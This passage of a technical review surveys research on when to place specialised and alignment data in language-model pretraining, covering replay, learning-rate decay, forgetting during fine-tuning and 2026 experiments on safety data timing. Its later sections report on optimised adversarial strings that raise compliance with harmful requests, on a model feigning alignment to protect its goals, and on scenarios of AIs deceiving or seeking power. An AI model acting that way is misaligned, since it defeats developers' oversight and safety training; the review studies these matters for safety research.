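"Replay" in the title means mixing general web text into the final stage. Developers usually do this to stop a model forgetting its general abilities, but here it also improved the model on the target data. In midtraining, replay raised data efficiency by a further factor of 1.5 for code, 1.9 for mathematics and 2.1 for instructions. Moving some of the target data into the first stage raised the total gain over midtraining without replay to a factor of 2.5 for mathematics and 4.8 for instructions, but left it at 1.5 for code.

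This fits poorly with the rule of saving the best data until last. For mathematics and instructions, the best arrangement used some of the target data early, and replay spreads the target data over a longer final stage. In earlier experiments with a cosine schedule, Kotha and Liang found that keeping the target data until the end was worse than spreading it evenly.

### When to start the decay

Luo et al. found that the best data should come last if the learning rate stays high, but Kotha and Liang found that mixing that data with general text over a longer period was better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that help reconcile these results.

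In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 21 billion more. They fixed how much of the continuation was mathematics, and changed only when the model read it. If mathematics makes up a share α of the continuation and a share γ of the mix once it enters, then:

point at which the mathematics enters = 1 − α/γ

When α is 10 per cent, pure mathematics fills the last tenth of the continuation. A mix that is a quarter mathematics has to start much earlier to use the same amount. The last column shows the average learning rate from the start of the mathematics data to the end of the run, assuming the rate falls linearly to zero over the whole continuation.

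| Mathematics in the late mix | When it enters | Average learning rate while training on it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% of the way through | 5% of the starting rate |
| 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 25% | 60% | 20% |

When the learning rate fell throughout the continuation, mixing the mathematics with web text gave a lower final loss on new mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving it all for the end was best. Both results held for three different amounts of mathematics, and for both mixture-of-experts and ordinary models.

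The learning rate can therefore explain much of the apparent conflict. In Kotha and Liang's midtraining runs, the decay had already begun when the target data was introduced, so spreading that data out with replay meant the model trained on some of it at a higher learning rate. They also suggest that replay reduces overfitting to a small dataset, but this is less likely to explain the newer experiment, in which no model trained on the mathematics more than once. The result also fits the continual pretraining test by Bergsma and colleagues, where mathematics worked better when placed a little past halfway than at the end of a decay to zero.

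The researchers then kept the order of the data fixed and moved the start of the decay. In all 19 of these comparisons, the best decay began well after the mathematics entered. For the 630-million-parameter model, it covered the last 40 per cent of the period containing mathematics if the mathematics entered all at once, or the last 20 per cent if its share rose gradually. For the mixture-of-experts models, the corresponding figures were 20 and 10 per cent. Starting the decay when the mathematics entered was worse for these models than having no decay.

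A developer who follows the common recipe of changing the data and the learning rate at the same moment may therefore be starting the decay too early. Concentrating the special data at the end also has a drawback. In the runs with mathematics, the loss on general web text was higher when the late mix contained a larger share of mathematics, whether or not the learning rate decayed.

The paper supports these findings with a simplified mathematical model, in which some features are shared by both kinds of data and others belong to only one. With a constant learning rate, the best order is all the general data followed by all the special data. If the learning rate decays strongly enough, the best order includes a period between the two in which the share of special data gradually rises.

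### How long the late phase should last

Feng and colleagues (2024) tested several starting points for their high-quality mix and got the best results when it filled the final 40 per cent of training. OLMo 2 13B was trained on its high-quality mix for only the last 5.7 per cent. Bergsma and colleagues argue that both choices were sensible, because the predicted re-evaluation curve has a wide valley for Feng and colleagues' training settings and a narrow one for OLMo 2's.

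This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Feng and colleagues' test cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of quantity, because starting the high-quality mix earlier also gives the model more of it. OLMo 2's developers used 5.7 per cent, but the match with the predicted curve doesn't show that another length would have been worse.

The largest Llama 3 model is the best-known case where late data made little difference. Meta's researchers annealed models on the training sets of GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MATH, which contains harder ones. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K's validation problems and by 6.4 per cent on MATH's, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that the large model was already good at reasoning and at learning from examples in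 its prompt, so it didn't need specialised training data.

Bergsma and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The large model's final phase lasted 40 million tokens, and each batch contained 16 million, so there were only about three updates, during which the learning rate fell from 1 per cent of its peak to zero. Together, the updates could have moved the parameters only about 1.5 per cent as far as a single update at the peak rate, so almost no dataset could have had much effect.

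Meta does not say how long the GSM8K and MATH test lasted, so this explanation holds only if the test used the same short phase. If it did, the result provides very little evidence about whether large models benefit from late data. Meta's explanation could also be true, but testing it would require annealing the large model for much longer.

### What an "outsized effect" means per token

The outsized effect often attributed to data near the end of training can have several causes. Suppose the last 5 per cent of a run's tokens bring 20 per cent of the total improvement in loss, about four times the average improvement per token. Lowering the learning rate would have produced some of that improvement on any text. Another part comes from the quality of the data, or from how little of it the model has seen before.

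Measuring the effect of position per token requires keeping the data and the learning-rate schedule the same and moving only the selected text. The effect is the difference in the final model divided by the number of tokens moved. By this measure, the effect of moving text to the end of a run varies. It was clearly positive in Luo et al.'s runs at a constant learning rate, but negative for mathematics at the end of a long decay.

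Benchmark scores can exaggerate the effect further. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Index-1.9B from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps of decay. Both used natural text with extra curated material, but one also had 7 per cent instruction data, or about 14 billion tokens at the model's usual batch size.

| Benchmark | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
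| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

A small amount of late data more than doubled the score on GSM8K. The model may have become better at mathematics, or it may have learned to answer questions in the expected form. Li and colleagues warn that the effect is large enough to reorder public leaderboards, and they released models trained with and without instruction data for others to compare. Of the released models, the one trained with instruction data scored higher on HellaSwag (80.69 against 62.63), but in the controlled test the one with instruction data scored lower. This suggests that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on details of the late data or the training.

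Scores can rise suddenly even when the data mix and learning rate stay the same. Index-1.9B's MMLU score rose from about 26 to 33 between 1 and 1.2 trillion training tokens, before either had changed, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

Developers differ on whether late training data should make a model familiar with benchmarks. Meta left benchmark training sets out of Llama 3's actual annealing data so that its scores would better reflect general ability. *Deep Ignorance* included instruction-like data so that its models would know the format of the tests. This is reasonable for comparing models that were all trained on such data, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of other models. Similarly, if late alignment data resembles the scenarios in a safety test, a model could score well because it recognises the format, so the test should also include situations that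 look quite different.

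## What earlier exposure gives that late exposure does not

The evidence for saving the best data until last comes mostly from tests of base models. But post-training changes the parameters again, and people who download an open model may fine-tune it further on their own data. Some researchers have therefore measured the effect of timing after this additional training. In their results, early exposure looks considerably better, and the model with the lowest loss at the end of pretraining is not always the best one to train further.

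### Starting specialised data sooner

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-family models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, each on 128 billion tokens. Every run began on C4 web text. At a chosen point, the researchers began mixing in specialised data and kept that mix until the end. They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets and measured the loss on web text and on unseen examples from those datasets.

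The specialised data helped when it matched the fine-tuning task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a mix with 20 per cent code lowered the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. A mix with 12 per cent mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. That model also forgot less, with a loss on web text after fine-tuning of 3.018 instead of 3.134. Mixes with instructions, general questions and answers, or better web text barely changed the loss on any fine-tuning task.

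Liu and colleagues' explanation is that code and mathematics look least like web text, so a model gains most from training on them before fine-tuning. They used word frequencies to measure how much closer each mix was to the fine-tuning data than C4 was, and this simple measure predicted the gains well. But the two domains with large gains also had the earliest starts. Code entered after 12.6 billion tokens and mathematics after about 42 billion, while the other mixes entered after about 84 billion to avoid repeating data.

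A separate test varied the timing directly, using only code and the two smallest model sizes. A mix with 80 per cent code gave the lowest loss on code when the code was added early, but did much worse than a 10 per cent mix when it was added after 105 billion tokens. Raising the share of code did not make up for a later start. In the three runs below, the loss on code rose with each delay. The last two columns are calculated from the length of the run and its cosine schedule.

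| Code enters after | Share of code in the mix | Total code tokens | Average learning rate from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion | 35% of peak |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion | 22% |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion | 11% |

The later runs did worse even though they contained about 50% more code. Liu and colleagues conclude that timing often matters more than proportion, and suggest that the model loses plasticity, the capacity to adapt to new kinds of data. The falling learning rate is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result, since the learning rate for the latest code was about a third of that for the earliest. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found that with a constant learning rate, saving mathematics until the end gave the lowest loss, measured before any fine-tuning.

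In a presentation at ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues advise starting earlier when the post-training data differs more from the pretraining data. This extrapolation is reasonable, but they varied the start time for only one domain.

### Why an earlier start might reduce forgetting

Their theoretical account concerns the conflict between two gradients. One shows how to lower the loss on general text and the other how to lower it on the fine-tuning task. If fine-tuning takes plain gradient steps with learning rate η, then one step changes the loss on general text by at most:

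−η × (general gradient · task gradient) + ½ × L × η² × |task gradient|²

The dot product in the first term is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, so that learning the task also helps with general text. It is negative when they conflict. The second term allows for the curvature of the general loss, which L limits. The task gradient cannot stay large for ever, because each step uses up some of the loss that remains on the task. Adding up all the steps therefore gives:

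forgetting ≤ η × total conflict + η × L × (task loss at the start − lowest possible task loss)

A model that has already trained on code starts fine-tuning with a lower loss on code, which shrinks the last term. The gradients may also conflict less along its fine-tuning path. The evidence for this is indirect. The final layer changed less during fine-tuning in models that had seen code in midtraining. The inequality gives only an upper bound, and it assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

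Keeping general text in the mix also seemed to help. A 160-million-parameter model trained on a mix with 20 per cent code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards had a Python loss of 2.134 after fine-tuning. A model of the same size that switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens had a loss of 2.219, although it trained on about twice as much code. It also forgot more, with a web text loss of 5.369 against 5.079. The two runs differed in start time, mix and average learning rate, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

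### Repeating a small dataset throughout pretraining

A company with a few hundred million tokens of specialised text would normally fine-tune an existing model on it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested mixing such text into pretraining as well. Working with the data company DatologyAI, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5 per cent drawn from a single specialised dataset. The three datasets they used covered music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, and each had about 300 million tokens. At 5 per cent, the model made about 33 passes over the dataset before fine-tuning.

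They then fine-tuned every model on the specialised dataset alone, repeating the dataset until the loss on unseen text stopped falling. The table compares models whose pretraining included the dataset with models trained on it only during fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Reduction in final loss | Pretraining tokens the standard method needs to match it | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
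|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times as many | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times as many | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times as many | 23% |

The reductions in loss matter even though they look small, because improving a language model by adding parameters or tokens takes a lot of compute. On proofs, the smaller model, which had seen proofs earlier, outperformed a model three times its size that had seen none before fine-tuning. Earlier exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice version of MATH and by up to 4 on questions about music theory.

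Models pretrained with specialised data also forgot less general text during fine-tuning. After pretraining, models with and without specialised data had about the same loss on general text. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with a larger share of chemistry in pretraining had a lower loss on both chemistry and general text. Baek and colleagues explain that these models began fine-tuning with less left to learn, so they needed smaller changes. The same prediction follows from Liu and colleagues' inequality.

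Fine-tuning also overfits sooner. Loss on unseen specialised text began to rise after about five passes in fine-tuning, whereas models could make tens of passes in pretraining before this happened, because general text made up most of every batch. The researchers predict the effect by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss on unseen text = loss on the repeated text + gap between the two

As training continues, the first part falls and the gap grows, so the best share of specialised text depends on how long the run is. For music, a 10 per cent share was best in runs under 30 billion tokens, but 2 per cent overtook 5 per cent at about 280 billion.

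Adding 10 or 20 per cent general text to fine-tuning as replay slowed the overfitting, but models pretrained without the music still did worse than those pretrained with it. Kotha and Liang's best arrangement for mathematics and instructions also combined replay with some early target data.

In another experiment, Baek and colleagues varied the amount of Japanese in the pretraining data before the model learned to translate from English into Japanese. When Japanese fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent of the monolingual text, the gain from including translations in pretraining rose from about 2 per cent to 5 per cent. This experiment isolates the effect of distance from web text better than the comparison between music and chemistry, because the task stayed the same. But it compares including translations in pretraining with withholding them until fine-tuning, so it does not show that data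 should enter in the first tenth of pretraining instead of halfway.

### Whether later fine-tuning can catch up

Enough fine-tuning might compensate for missing pretraining data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) tested this on models with 8 billion parameters, each pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. One model had no dedicated reasoning data, while a fifth of the data for the others was questions with worked answers, mainly in mathematics, code and science. These questions came from a small set of 1.2 million examples with long, careful answers, a varied set of 336 billion tokens, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the small set.

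| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, but twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so scores can only be compared within a column. With twice the fine-tuning data, the first model still scored lower than every model that had trained on reasoning data earlier. The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points from doubling, instead of about 4, but its starting score is an average over several fine-tuning datasets. After reinforcement learning, the model pretrained on both sets averaged 56.7, and the model pretrained without reasoning data averaged 37.9.

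Adding the small set to the large one did not change the average score after pretraining but raised it by 4 points after fine-tuning, so testing only the base model would have missed the benefit.

Akter and colleagues found that doubling the usual fine-tuning did not make up for leaving reasoning data out of pretraining. They conclude that fine-tuning cannot fully replace that data, which goes further than their results, because a model might catch up with more fine-tuning data or larger updates. The models with reasoning data in pretraining saw about 200 billion more tokens of it. The examples in the small set average over 10,000 tokens, so the normal fine-tuning run of 4.8 million samples would be roughly 50 billion tokens and the doubled run 100 billion. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate one-sixtieth of the pretraining peak. No model was given reasoning data only near the end of pretraining,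 so the experiment does not test the usual practice of adding it in midtraining.

### Learning new facts late in pretraining

If models become less adaptable during pretraining, late data would be at a disadvantage even with the same number of tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for this in the feed-forward layers of OLMo. Such a layer computes its output by adding up many stored vectors, with weights that depend on the input. The researchers treat these vectors as the model's memory and measure how evenly the model uses them:

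knowledge entropy of a layer = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the average share of the total weight that goes to vector i. With four vectors in equal use, the entropy is 1.39. If one vector takes 85 per cent of the weight and the others 5 per cent each, the entropy is 0.59. Knowledge entropy, summed over all layers, fell steadily during pretraining in both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. A heavily used vector also receives larger updates, so new facts may keep overwriting the same few vectors.

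Kim and colleagues resumed training from several checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, along with invented facts like those Chang and colleagues used. The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter model. Learning is the percentage improvement in the log-probability of the new facts, and forgetting is the percentage fall in the average score on six general benchmarks.

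| Pretraining completed | Learning at a rate of 0.0004 | Forgetting at 0.0004 | Learning at 0.0001 | Forgetting at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 25.2 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 21.4 | 17.0 | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 18.8 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 7.3 |

At the higher learning rate, the finished model learned fewer of the new facts and forgot more of what it had already learned. At the lower rate, it learned about as well as the others. The apparent loss of plasticity therefore depends heavily on how abruptly the learning rate rises again after pretraining. This reduces the conflict with Chang and colleagues, who found that OLMo gained about as much from a passage seen late in pretraining as from one seen early. But even at the lower rate, the finished model still forgot three times as much as the earliest checkpoint.

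The researchers also tested whether low entropy contributed to the problem. When they increased the parameters that activate the less-used half of the finished model's memory vectors, the model learned more new facts and forgot less. Reducing those parameters had the opposite effect. However, the adjusted model still did worse than a mid-pretraining checkpoint with similar entropy, and the adjustment tended to harm earlier checkpoints. Narrow use of memory may therefore explain part of the problem, but not all of it.

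### Learning rate, annealing and sharpness

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a similar increase in fragility. Longer pretraining makes parameters more sensitive to later updates and can lower performance after instruction tuning.

Watts and colleagues trace this to the curvature, or sharpness, in their approximation of forgetting. In their 60-million-parameter models, the curvature along the fine-tuning path rose as pretraining continued.

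The learning rate influences how sharp a region the model can settle in. With a high rate, the updates overshoot the bottom of a narrow valley and throw the model out of it. For plain gradient descent, researchers have found that the steepest curvature tends to hover around a value set by the rate:

largest curvature ≈ 2 / learning rate

Halving the learning rate allows the model to settle where the curvature is twice as high. Annealing lowers the loss, but it can leave the model in a region where later updates do more harm.

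Watts and colleagues varied the length of annealing in runs of 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned the models on code. Annealing over the last 20 per cent of the run gave the best base model, but annealing over the last 5 per cent, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting general text. Higher peak learning rates also improved the trade-off, even when they were high enough to make the base model worse.

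Sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to find a flatter region directly. At each step, it moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This doubles the computation, so the researchers also tested it in the late phase alone. They used it to midtrain OLMo 2 1B on 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The base model scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, against 43.2 with the standard optimiser. Compared with the standard optimiser's model, it forgot 31 and 22 per cent less after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and 35 per cent less after fine-tuning on instructions, but no less after fine-tuning on music. Curvature did not predict forgetting exactly. In the smaller models, the approximation based on it usually overestimated forgetting, especially after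 long pretraining.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a similar reversal in larger models. In one comparison, the researchers pretrained every model at a constant learning rate, then either lowered the rate to zero in midtraining or kept it constant. At 8 billion parameters, lowering the rate raised the average score on base-model benchmarks by 2.1 points but reduced the score on a different set of tests after fine-tuning by 2.5. At 1 billion parameters, the gain was 0.1 points and the drop was 0.8. The researchers searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, so an unsuitable rate is unlikely to explain the lower scores after fine-tuning.

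These experiments changed the schedule or the optimiser, not the position of the data. They are still relevant to data placed at the end, because a long decay may help a base model predict that data but also make the same knowledge easier to disturb.

### Holding the amount of data fixed

Early exposure may help simply because the model trains on more of the special data. This could account for much of the gain in Akter and colleagues' experiment. It is a less convincing explanation of Baek and colleagues' results, because they trained the late models on repeated passes through the data until further passes stopped helping. Early exposure did allow more repetition in total, but the late models would have overfit if those extra passes had been added to fine-tuning.

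In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more directly. (A different Feng led the 2024 tests of how long a high-quality final mix should last.) The 2026 team pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of music, and finally on chemistry. The chemistry stage tests whether what a model learned about music survives training on something unrelated.

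The first experiment varied how much of the music data was also included in pretraining, from none to all of it. Every model was then trained on music until it stopped improving, and all of them reached about the same loss on music. After further training on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower loss on music. Two models can therefore have similar losses after post-training but differ greatly in how much they retain after further training.

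The early models in that experiment still had up to one extra pass over the music. In the second experiment, each model made one pass over the music, and the researchers varied only how they split that pass between pretraining and the dedicated music stage. Moving music into pretraining raised the loss on music before the chemistry stage but lowered it afterwards. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

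| Comparison | Amount of target data |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, later starts with larger shares of code | Later versions had about half as much again |
| Baek and colleagues, 300-million-token datasets | Early versions had up to 33 extra passes; all models repeated the data in fine-tuning until it stopped helping |
| Akter and colleagues | Early versions had about 200 billion extra tokens |
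| Feng and colleagues, first experiment | Early versions had up to one extra pass; all models then trained until they stopped improving |
| Feng and colleagues, second experiment | The same for every model |

The last row is the best evidence that timing itself matters, but it covers only one pair of subjects and one learning rate for the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues also found that early exposure helped in other orders, including instructions followed by chemistry, and in models with 1 billion parameters, but those tests did not hold the total amount fixed. They propose that mixing the music with general text lets the model develop separate features for it, which later training is less likely to disturb. They recommend using both stages because concentrated training on music still gave the best immediate result. Replay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during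 training) improved retention further when added to the music stage.

With only 30 million tokens of music, however, Baek and colleagues found in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* that adding the music late, at 1 per cent of the mix in the last 20 billion tokens, worked better than mixing it in from the start. They blame excessive repetition for the poor results of early exposure. But one of their early-exposure runs used music at 0.1 per cent of the mix over 200 billion tokens, which also comes to about seven passes, so repetition alone cannot explain the difference. The learning rate cannot explain it either, because it was still about 98 per cent of its peak when they stopped training, a tenth of the way through a cosine schedule. The model may have forgotten much of the music between passes, because there were so few of them over such a long run.

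The two results are compatible because the final training stage differed. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned on the same music and measured how well the model predicted more of it, which favours a model recently trained on the music. Feng and colleagues trained on chemistry before testing the music, which favours a model that retains its knowledge of music through further training.

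## Experiments that varied when alignment data was introduced

Further training always follows the alignment data used to train a base model, as it followed the music in Feng and colleagues' tests. A low loss on the alignment data also matters to developers only if it helps the model act well.

The simplest argument for placing alignment data late starts from what models retain:

1. A finished model best predicts the texts it read late in the run, or slightly before the end if the learning rate decayed to zero.
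2. The texts that a model predicts best have the most influence on how it acts.
3. Post-training leaves that influence in place.
4. Developers should therefore put alignment data near the end of base training.

The first step has good evidence, at least for models trained from scratch, but the second is weak. In the invented example of ten thousand stories about AI systems that admit their mistakes, a disposition to report errors could depend on all the stories together. It could also depend on general concepts, such as what it means to conceal something and which character in a text is the AI. The model keeps using those concepts on ordinary text long after the last story, so it could forget the wording of every story while the disposition stayed just as strong.

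Some of the results on loss are consistent with this. Bergsma and colleagues, for example, found that code in the first tenth of a training run had a small but lasting benefit. But a model's concepts might fade too. Only experiments that measure behaviour can settle the question, and three groups published such experiments in 2026.

### The case for starting at the beginning

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue that developers should introduce values from the first token of pretraining. They hypothesise that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, each with their own values, in order to predict text by many different people, and that post-training assembles the assistant from these speakers. If none of them has the values the developer wants, the assistant would be a patchwork whose good behaviour is superficial. Pretraining also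 covers far more situations than post-training, so it gives a model more opportunities to learn how its values apply.

These are good reasons to use alignment data before post-training, but they don't favour the first tenth of pretraining over the last. A model that learns to imitate an honest assistant 95 per cent of the way through pretraining can still do so when post-training begins. The case for starting early also depends on the claim that what a model learns first shapes how it learns everything else. To support this, Minder and colleagues cite several studies of early exposure, including those by Baek and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues on specialised text.

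Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, give a different reason. A model might realise that it is in training and pretend to share the developer's goals so that training does not change its own. If a model begins post-training with good dispositions, it may be less likely to acquire a bad goal and then protect it. Because this argument concerns the model's state at the start of post-training, it supports whichever placement works best in the base model. In their experiment, the latest placement worked best.

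In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe two risks. Later fine-tuning might easily undo the effects of safety data introduced only at the end of pretraining, while safety data introduced too early might harm a model's abilities or make it too cautious.

### Starting safety data at 0, 20 or 60 per cent

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Before introducing the safety data, they trained the models only on text that had passed a safety filter.

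The safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It reports that building safety into pretraining lowered the success rate of attacks on standard benchmarks from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The data has three main parts:

- **Rewritten pages.** A language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the useful facts but explain why the activity was dangerous.
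- **Refusals.** The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant declines a request, briefly explains why and sometimes offers a safe alternative.
- **Harm tags.** Some runs also had a special marker scattered through harmful text, with a 5 per cent chance of appearing at each token. The model learned to expect the marker wherever the content was harmful.

The tags allow a safer way of generating text, called SafeBeam. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam generates ten continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half in which the harm tag is most likely to come next.

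The researchers tested the models at three stages: as base models, after instruction tuning that included some refusals, and after one further pass of training on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The last stage simulates a customer fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. A separate test used an algorithm to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. The table gives the start times with the lowest attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or openings that the model went along with.

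| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20–60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20–60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised string | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the least safe base model was the one trained only on text filtered to be safe, with no safety data added. Filtering alone had not taught it how to handle the opening of a harmful document.

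The timing of the alignment data mattered most after the models were fine-tuned on mathematics. Sam and colleagues plot attack success for the instruction-tuned models on an axis that ends at about 6 per cent, so any differences between start times were small. After the fine-tuning on mathematics, the axis runs to 60 per cent. A developer who tested only the instruction-tuned models could easily have concluded that the start time didn't matter.

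Sam and colleagues conclude that introducing safety data earlier generally makes models more robust. This fits their SafeBeam results better than their results with ordinary sampling, where it was often best to wait until 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. They suggest that the effects of safety training may last longer if the model first learns from general text.

They acknowledge that starting earlier also meant training on more safety data. If the mix stayed the same once safety data was introduced, the model that started at 0 per cent was trained on 2.5 times as much of it as the one that started at 60 per cent. The extra data could explain why SafeBeam worked best with an early start, because the model had longer to learn where the tag belonged. It is a poor explanation for the results under ordinary sampling, where models with less safety data often did better.

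The researchers also tested whether the models represented safe and harmful text differently. They recorded the final layer's activations at the end of each text and trained a simple classifier on them, using 500 safe and 500 harmful examples. The classifier separated the two kinds best when the model had trained with harm tags from the start. Without tags, introducing the alignment data earlier helped only slightly. Learning to predict the tags trains a model to recognise harmful text, which may be the main reason for the better separation.

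This result concerns the models' internal representations, not their behavior. The models whose final layers best separated harmful text from harmless text were not the ones that refused most often under ordinary sampling. SafeBeam partly corrects this mismatch by having the program that runs the model use those representations to reject harmful continuations.

Early safety data did not make the models noticeably over-cautious. With ordinary sampling, the models that received safety data from the start of pretraining, or from 20 per cent of the way through, were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, an early start led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models gave were more helpful. The error ranges on attack success come from sampling each model five times, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs.

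### Accounts of well-behaved AIs, throughout or only late

Tice and colleagues used data that describes how AI systems behave in general, whereas refusals show a model how to respond to one kind of request. They wanted to test whether models come to behave the way their training data says AI systems behave. Much writing about AI concerns systems that deceive people or seek power. A model trained on it might learn to associate such behaviour with AI assistants, then produce it when acting as one.

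The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They measured the effect with 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values.

For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which AIs face a similar situation, choose the aligned action and explain why they avoided the alternative. The documents included news stories, research papers, science fiction and other genres. The other 1,503 scenarios, based on textbooks, had no matching documents, so these scenarios test whether the effect extends to new situations.

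The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option. "Throughout" means that synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of both pretraining and midtraining.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of misaligned AIs throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of aligned AIs throughout | 9% | 6% |

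Random choice between two options would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model was close to chance on the first set. The rise to 51 per cent is therefore weak evidence that training on text about bad AIs makes a model choose badly. The fall to 9 per cent is much more convincing, especially since the second set showed a similar fall.

Tice and colleagues then compared three ways of inserting the documents about aligned AIs.

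| Version | Synthetic tokens in pretraining | Synthetic tokens in midtraining | Synthetic tokens in an extra final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5 billion | 500 million | None |
| Midtraining only | None | 500 million | None |
| Final stage only | None | None | 500 million, plus 500 million of ordinary midtraining text |

In the base models, later insertion had a larger effect, even though the late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic data. This is what we would expect from the argument from recency. However, half of the text in the final stage was synthetic, compared with 1 per cent in midtraining, so the higher concentration may explain part of the larger effect.

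The throughout and midtraining-only versions had the same synthetic data in midtraining, so the main difference is the 5 billion tokens that the throughout version had already been trained on. This early data brought no visible benefit in the base model, where the throughout version chose the misaligned option more often than the midtraining-only version. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

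All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the version with alignment data throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option in 13.2 per cent of cases, and the final-stage version in 15.2 per cent. The final-stage version had the lower rate before post-training, so it lost more of its improvement. The results on music showed a similar pattern.

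A gap of two percentage points is weak evidence that one version is better. Each version was trained only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and the error bars cover only changes in the wording of the prompt. Another run with the same data in a different order might have reversed the result. A safer conclusion is that a small amount of late data did about as well as roughly ten times as much data spread over the run. The experiment did not test 500 million tokens spread over the whole run, or 5.5 billion at the end.

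After post-training, a large difference remained between models trained with and without the documents. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that saw the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained without them. In several cases, though, post-training made well-aligned models slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with users' harmful requests, while the scenarios concerned the AI's own deception or pursuit of power.

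Timing also mattered for the documents about misaligned AIs. A model trained on them throughout ended up better aligned after post-training than the ordinary model, but the harm persisted when they were introduced only late. This may be because early exposure gives a model a clear concept of bad behaviour, which post-training can then target. The base model trained without safety data in Sam and colleagues' experiment may have lacked such a concept. If this is right, developers should worry more about bad examples at the end of a training run than at the beginning.

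Inserting the data late reduced general ability slightly less than inserting it throughout. The average over seven benchmarks was 49 per cent for the ordinary model, 45 for the throughout version and 47 for both late versions. The pattern varied by benchmark, however. The throughout version fell from 85 to 74 per cent on easy science questions, while the late versions lost more than the throughout version on MMLU.

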